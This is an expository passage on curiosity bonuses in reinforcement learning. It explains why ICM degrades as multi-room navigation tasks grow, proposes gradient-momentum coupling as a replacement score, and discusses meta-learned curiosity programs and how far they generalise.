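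Blad and colleagues attribute the decline to the agent's turning. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, so turning reveals tiles that weren't in its previous view. The forward model can't predict these tiles however long it trains, so turning keeps earning a bonus. ICM's features don't filter this out, because the change in the visible layout helps the inverse dynamics model identify a turn. In a larger task, the agent spends more time turning instead of crossing rooms.

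To test this, they kept ICM's networks and training but replaced the prediction error with gradient-momentum coupling (GMC). The gradient of a training example shows how each parameter of the forward model would have to change to reduce the error. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. GMC multiplies the two for each parameter, rescales the results and adds up their absolute values.

Suppose noise pushes one parameter alternately by +1 and −1, while something learnable steadily pushes another by 0.3. The first parameter's momentum is close to zero, so its product is too. The second has a momentum of 0.3 and a product of 0.09. So the learnable example gets the larger bonus, even though the noise causes larger gradients.

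The GMC agent still solved the six-room task. It also turned less and moved forward more than the ICM agent in all four tasks, and the difference grew with the number of rooms. This supports the explanation, because the two agents used the same kind of features and differed only in how they scored those features. It doesn't prove that turning caused the failure, since an agent that is stuck for another reason may also turn more.

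In Andres and colleagues' experiments, ICM solved seven small rooms but failed on seven larger ones. The number of rooms at which ICM stops helping probably depends on room size, training time and other settings. GMC's success comes from a single family of tasks, and Blad and colleagues chose its settings through preliminary experiments. They leave tests with camera images and continuous movement to future work.

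### Searching for a bonus that works in many environments

If one environment is a poor guide, a designer can choose the bonus for a range of environments. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) automated this choice in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*. Their objective, nearly the same as in the optimal reward problem, is to find the program C that maximises a learning agent's total task reward, averaged over environments.

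Each candidate is a short program that calculates the agent's reward at every step. It has two parts:

1. The first part calculates a bonus from the current state, the action and the next state. It can use neural networks, memories of past states and searches for similar states.
2. The second part combines the bonus with the task reward. It also receives the fraction of training time that has passed, so a program can reduce the bonus as training goes on.

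RND can be written as one such program. The same program can run in very different environments because the software chooses networks suited to the input, whether images or lists of numbers. Alet and colleagues limited programs to seven building blocks, which still left tens of thousands of candidates. Testing them all in the most computationally demanding environments would have taken decades of computing time on a graphics card.

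They therefore narrowed the search in several ways. They removed duplicates by running programs on the same invented data and comparing the outputs. They also discarded programs whose networks could reach a perfect score while ignoring the input. The remaining programs had to do well in environments that needed little compute before moving on to more demanding ones. A simple model predicted each program's performance from the operations it contained, and they tested the most promising programs first. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the real results, but this ordering still found most of the best programs after searching half of the candidates.

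The search produced two new programs that matched or outperformed published bonuses. They worked in tasks as different as navigating a grid from images, landing a simulated spacecraft and controlling simulated walking and hopping bodies. They transferred much more widely than the trained network weights reused in earlier work, which Alet and colleagues describe as generalising only between very similar tasks, such as different mazes or slopes.

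The programs carry over a method of exploring but no knowledge about a particular world. RND's networks, for example, start again from random weights in each new environment. By contrast, the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiment encodes a useful fact about every environment in the set, but would be pointless in a world without thirst. A general program lacks this kind of advantage but can be used in a wider range of environments.

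The search also favours bonuses that help in easy tasks. Alet and colleagues accept that testing first in environments that need little compute may remove programs that would do well in complex ones, and argue that such programs are less general anyway. But in Blad and colleagues' results, ICM did slightly worse than no bonus with two rooms and clearly better with three and four, so a strict test on the two-room task would have removed it.

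The programs found by the search still depend on the agent, because Alet and colleagues used PPO with fixed settings throughout. The Atari experiments with Rainbow give some reason to expect that a different learning algorithm would need another search.
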